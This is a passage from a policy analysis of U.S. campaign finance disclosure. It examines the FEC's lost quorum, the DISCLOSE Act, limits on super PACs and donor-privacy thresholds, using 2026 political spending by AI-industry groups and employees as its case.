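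The FEC's pending cases rose from 161 in April 2025 to 195 at the end of that year and 307 by June 30, 2026. According to the agency's *Status of Enforcement 3rd Qtr 2026* (2026), it closed no cases and imposed no civil penalties in the nine months to June. In the previous fiscal year, it closed 154 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its lawyers kept working, so by late July 157 of their reports were awaiting a vote by the commissioners. The agency also listed 95 cases as close to the five-year statute of limitations, apparently meaning within 18 months of it.

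Even with a quorum, the FEC would not have given voters a ruling on Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Leading the Future's vendors. Cases the FEC closed in fiscal 2025 took 502 days on average. At that pace, a complaint filed in May 2026 would be resolved in the fall of 2027.

The loss of advisory opinions mattered more during the campaign, because the FEC normally has to answer a request within 60 days. Perplex AI could have asked whether a company related to a federal contractor may fund a super PAC, and a nonprofit could have asked which gifts count as having a "political purpose". Without a quorum, the FEC could not give either of them a binding answer.

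President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026, but the Senate Rules Committee didn't hold a hearing until November 17. By then Republicans had lost both houses of Congress in the midterms and had until January to confirm the nominees (Greenwood, 2026, *Senate Panel Holds Long-Awaited Hearing for Trump's FEC Picks*). The committee approved them on a party-line vote on December 1. As of the next day, the full Senate had not yet voted (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Confirmation looked likely because Republicans still held 53 seats.

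Even if the Senate confirms both, the FEC will have two Democrats and two Republicans, and it can act only if all four agree. The Heritage Action case failed despite majorities of 3-2 and 3-1, so a quorum alone may not lead to much enforcement of the rules on nonprofits' donors.

### Prosecutors and private lawsuits

The Justice Department can prosecute "knowing and willful" violations without the FEC's approval, as it did after FTX collapsed. Prosecutors also have five years to file charges, so a straw donation made in June 2026 could lead to charges until June 2031.

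Criminal law works best against clear fraud. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a nonprofit knowingly broke a disclosure duty when FEC commissioners couldn't agree on its scope. The Justice Department also answers to the president, whereas neither party can act alone at the FEC. In April 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to investigate straw and foreign donations made through online platforms, in a memorandum that named ActBlue.

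A private group that files a complaint with the FEC can sue the agency if it doesn't act within 120 days. If a court finds the delay unlawful and the FEC still does nothing, the group can sue the alleged violator directly. Lee Goodman, a former Republican chair of the FEC, told NOTUS that more lawsuits were "the greatest downside" of the missing quorum. Such a suit could force an AI nonprofit to hand over donor records to a political opponent's lawyers unless a judge protected them.

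### The DISCLOSE Act

Democrats have introduced versions of the DISCLOSE Act since 2010, and Senate Republicans last blocked it on a 49-49 vote in 2022. Recent versions cover 501(c)(4) groups, super PACs and most other organizations that spend more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in an election cycle. Such a group would have 24 hours to report its spending and name everyone who had given it $10,000 or more during the cycle. Money sent to another group for campaign work would count as spending, so passing it through a super PAC wouldn't hide the donors.

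The bill has two main exceptions. A donor who forbids political use of a gift can stay private if the group agrees and keeps the money separate, and a group that pays for campaign work from a dedicated account has to name only that account's donors. The bill also exempts donors who would face serious threats or reprisals.

The bill would have changed the 2026 AI filings most by requiring Public First Action to name the large donors behind the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs. Anthropic's restricted $40 million wouldn't have triggered disclosure if the nonprofit had kept it separate. The bill would also have made the super PACs report sooner. Public First's super PAC would have had to name Dario Amodei about a month before Alex Bores's primary, instead of three weeks after, because it started passing money to Jobs and Democracy on May 22.

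Leading the Future would have had much less to disclose, because its super PACs already name their donors. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, could have kept its donors private as long as it spent money only on policy advocacy. Under the law, Public First would therefore have lost an advantage over its rival, and some donors who work at AI companies would have lost their privacy. Voters would have learned the donors' names, but some donors would probably have given less or asked that their money go only to lobbying.

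Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but the bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it.

### Limits on super PACs

Campaign Legal Center wants stricter disclosure and an end to unlimited spending. If super PACs had the same annual limit as traditional PACs, $5,000 per donor, the seven largest individual donors to the Public First super PAC could have given it at most $35,000 combined in 2026, instead of $3.9 million. Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans could have given Leading the Future at most $30,000 combined over two years, instead of $75 million.

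If gifts to super PACs were limited, both networks would lose most of their power, and employees who give directly to candidates would matter more. Rich donors might move their money into nonprofits that buy their own ads, so the limit would have to cover those nonprofits too. Courts have held that limits on gifts to super PACs are unconstitutional, so the change would require a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment.

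### What the FEC has recommended for small donors

In December 2024, when the FEC still had a quorum, its commissioners unanimously sent Congress 17 recommendations, which Garr (2024), in *Commission transmits 2024 legislative recommendations*, listed. Two would give small donors more privacy. (Another would ban helping someone make a straw donation, which could reach organizers as well as donors.)

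Dara Lindenbaum, a Democratic FEC commissioner, argued in May 2024 that the FEC should publish only a donor's city, state and zip code, though committees would still give it the full address (*Statement of Commissioner Dara Lindenbaum*). She noted that California and Texas already do this online. She also pointed out that major donors often have advisers who tell them to list another address, while most people don't think of it until their home address is already public. Amodei's use of a private mailbox fits the pattern she described for major donors.

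Hiding street addresses would have left every name, employer and amount in the AI filings unchanged. The change would most help donors who fear strangers coming to their homes, but it wouldn't help those who fear how an employer or a government personnel office might react. Researchers would lose one way to tell apart two people with the same name and zip code, but the FEC would still have the full addresses to check contribution limits.

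The FEC wants Congress to stop requiring conduits such as ActBlue and WinRed to name every small donor, and to set a reporting threshold for them like the $200 one for committees. Its main reason is workload. Some donors split one gift among so many campaigns that a single share is less than a dollar, and the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) attributes more than 80% of the growth in reported transactions from 2016 to 2020 to conduits.

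With such a threshold, a researcher who gave Bores $50 through ActBlue would not have appeared in the public record, but someone who gave his campaign $300 would still have appeared in its report. The change would also have removed many of the duplicate entries that lead people to overcount employees' gifts. Journalists and fraud investigators would lose some detail, since a pattern of tiny gifts can reveal stolen identities or straw donors. That loss seems acceptable if campaigns keep the records and the FEC can still get them.

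### Raising the $200 threshold

The commissioners asked Congress to raise several reporting thresholds for inflation, but not the $200 threshold for naming donors. Congress set it in 1979, when $200 was worth about $900 in today's money. The Institute for Free Speech, which opposes many disclosure rules, has urged Congress to reconsider whether a gift that small justifies the possible harms of publishing the donor's details.

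A $1,000 disclosure threshold would have hidden very little of the AI money. At least half of the gifts that Anthropic employees made to campaigns through March 2026 were for $3,500 or more. The threshold would have made it harder for opponents and hiring officials to look up donors who gave a few hundred dollars. But raising the threshold without changing the conduit rule would do almost nothing for people who give through ActBlue, because the platform would still report their names.

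### Redactions for donors who face threats

Commissioners have disagreed about letting individual donors hide their details. Dickerson proposed a confidential process for this in 2024. CREW objected that it could hide very large donors, and the proposal failed 3-3, according to CREW's *FEC should not block disclosure of large political donors through secret proceedings* (2024). Lindenbaum objected partly on practical grounds, because the FEC can't remove information that other websites have already copied.

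The FEC proposed a narrower rule that December in *Modification and Redaction of Contributor Information* (2024). It would let donors with a "reasonable probability" of facing threats, harassment or reprisals ask the agency to hide their address, occupation or employer, but not their name. The public comment period ended in February 2025, and the agency can't adopt a final rule without a quorum.

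The hardest part of this proposal is deciding whether to redact the employer's name. An engineer at an AI company may attract attention because of that detail. But if an employee gave a super PAC $500,000 and the FEC hid the employer, voters would lose the most useful fact in the entry. A rule could let any donor's address be redacted but limit employer redactions to small donors.

### What groups can do without a new law

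Public First Action could announce that it will name every future donor who gives $100,000 or more for election work. It may have promised its existing donors privacy, so it would need their permission before naming them. Some large donors might then give to a group that discloses less about its donors, and Leading the Future would not have to make the same commitment for Build American AI.

Public First Action could publish the number of its election donors and the share of the money that came from the largest few, without naming anyone. It could also keep separate accounts for education and elections. FEC rules already let a group that pays for certain broadcast ads from a dedicated account name only the donors to that account. Public First Action could pay its super PACs from the elections account, tell donors that gifts to that account will be public, and have an outside accountant confirm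 that Anthropic's money stayed in the education account. Separate accounts wouldn't stop Anthropic's gift from freeing other money for campaigns, but they would let outsiders check that the company's restriction had been followed.

### Naming large donors and shielding small ones

A compromise combining several of these ideas could require super PACs and nonprofits to name anyone who gave $10,000 or more for election work, and campaigns to name donors who gave more than $1,000. Conduits would follow the same thresholds, and nobody's street address would be public.

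Almost all the money that named individuals gave the Public First super PAC would still be disclosed, because more than 99% of it came from the seven people who each gave at least $250,000. Voters would gain most from learning who the nonprofit's big election donors are, since those names are now private. A recruiter's $300 gift to a candidate would not appear in any public record. These changes would address most of the practical concerns on both sides, but not the objections that nobody should have to reveal their political beliefs or that rich people shouldn't be able to spend so much.

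Campaigns need a separate threshold because nobody can give a candidate more than $7,000 across a primary and general election. If campaigns also used a $10,000 threshold, none of the 45 Anthropic employees who gave Bores a combined $254,000 would appear in his reports. Even a $1,000 threshold could hide a large total if hundreds of people at one company each gave $900. Campaigns could fix that by reporting the total from each employer without naming the small donors.

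Gift splitting would be a manageable problem. Giving $1 million in amounts under $10,000 would require more than 100 groups, though giving $50,000 that way would require only six. The rules would have to treat groups under common control as one recipient.

The compromise fails large donors who are also vulnerable. The $200,000 that OpenAI engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe gave Guardrails Alliance was enough to give voters a strong claim to know his name, but he was also opposing his company's president. An exemption for proven threats wouldn't help someone whose employer quietly denied them a promotion. It would help a donor who feared the government even less, because they would have to ask the government for it.
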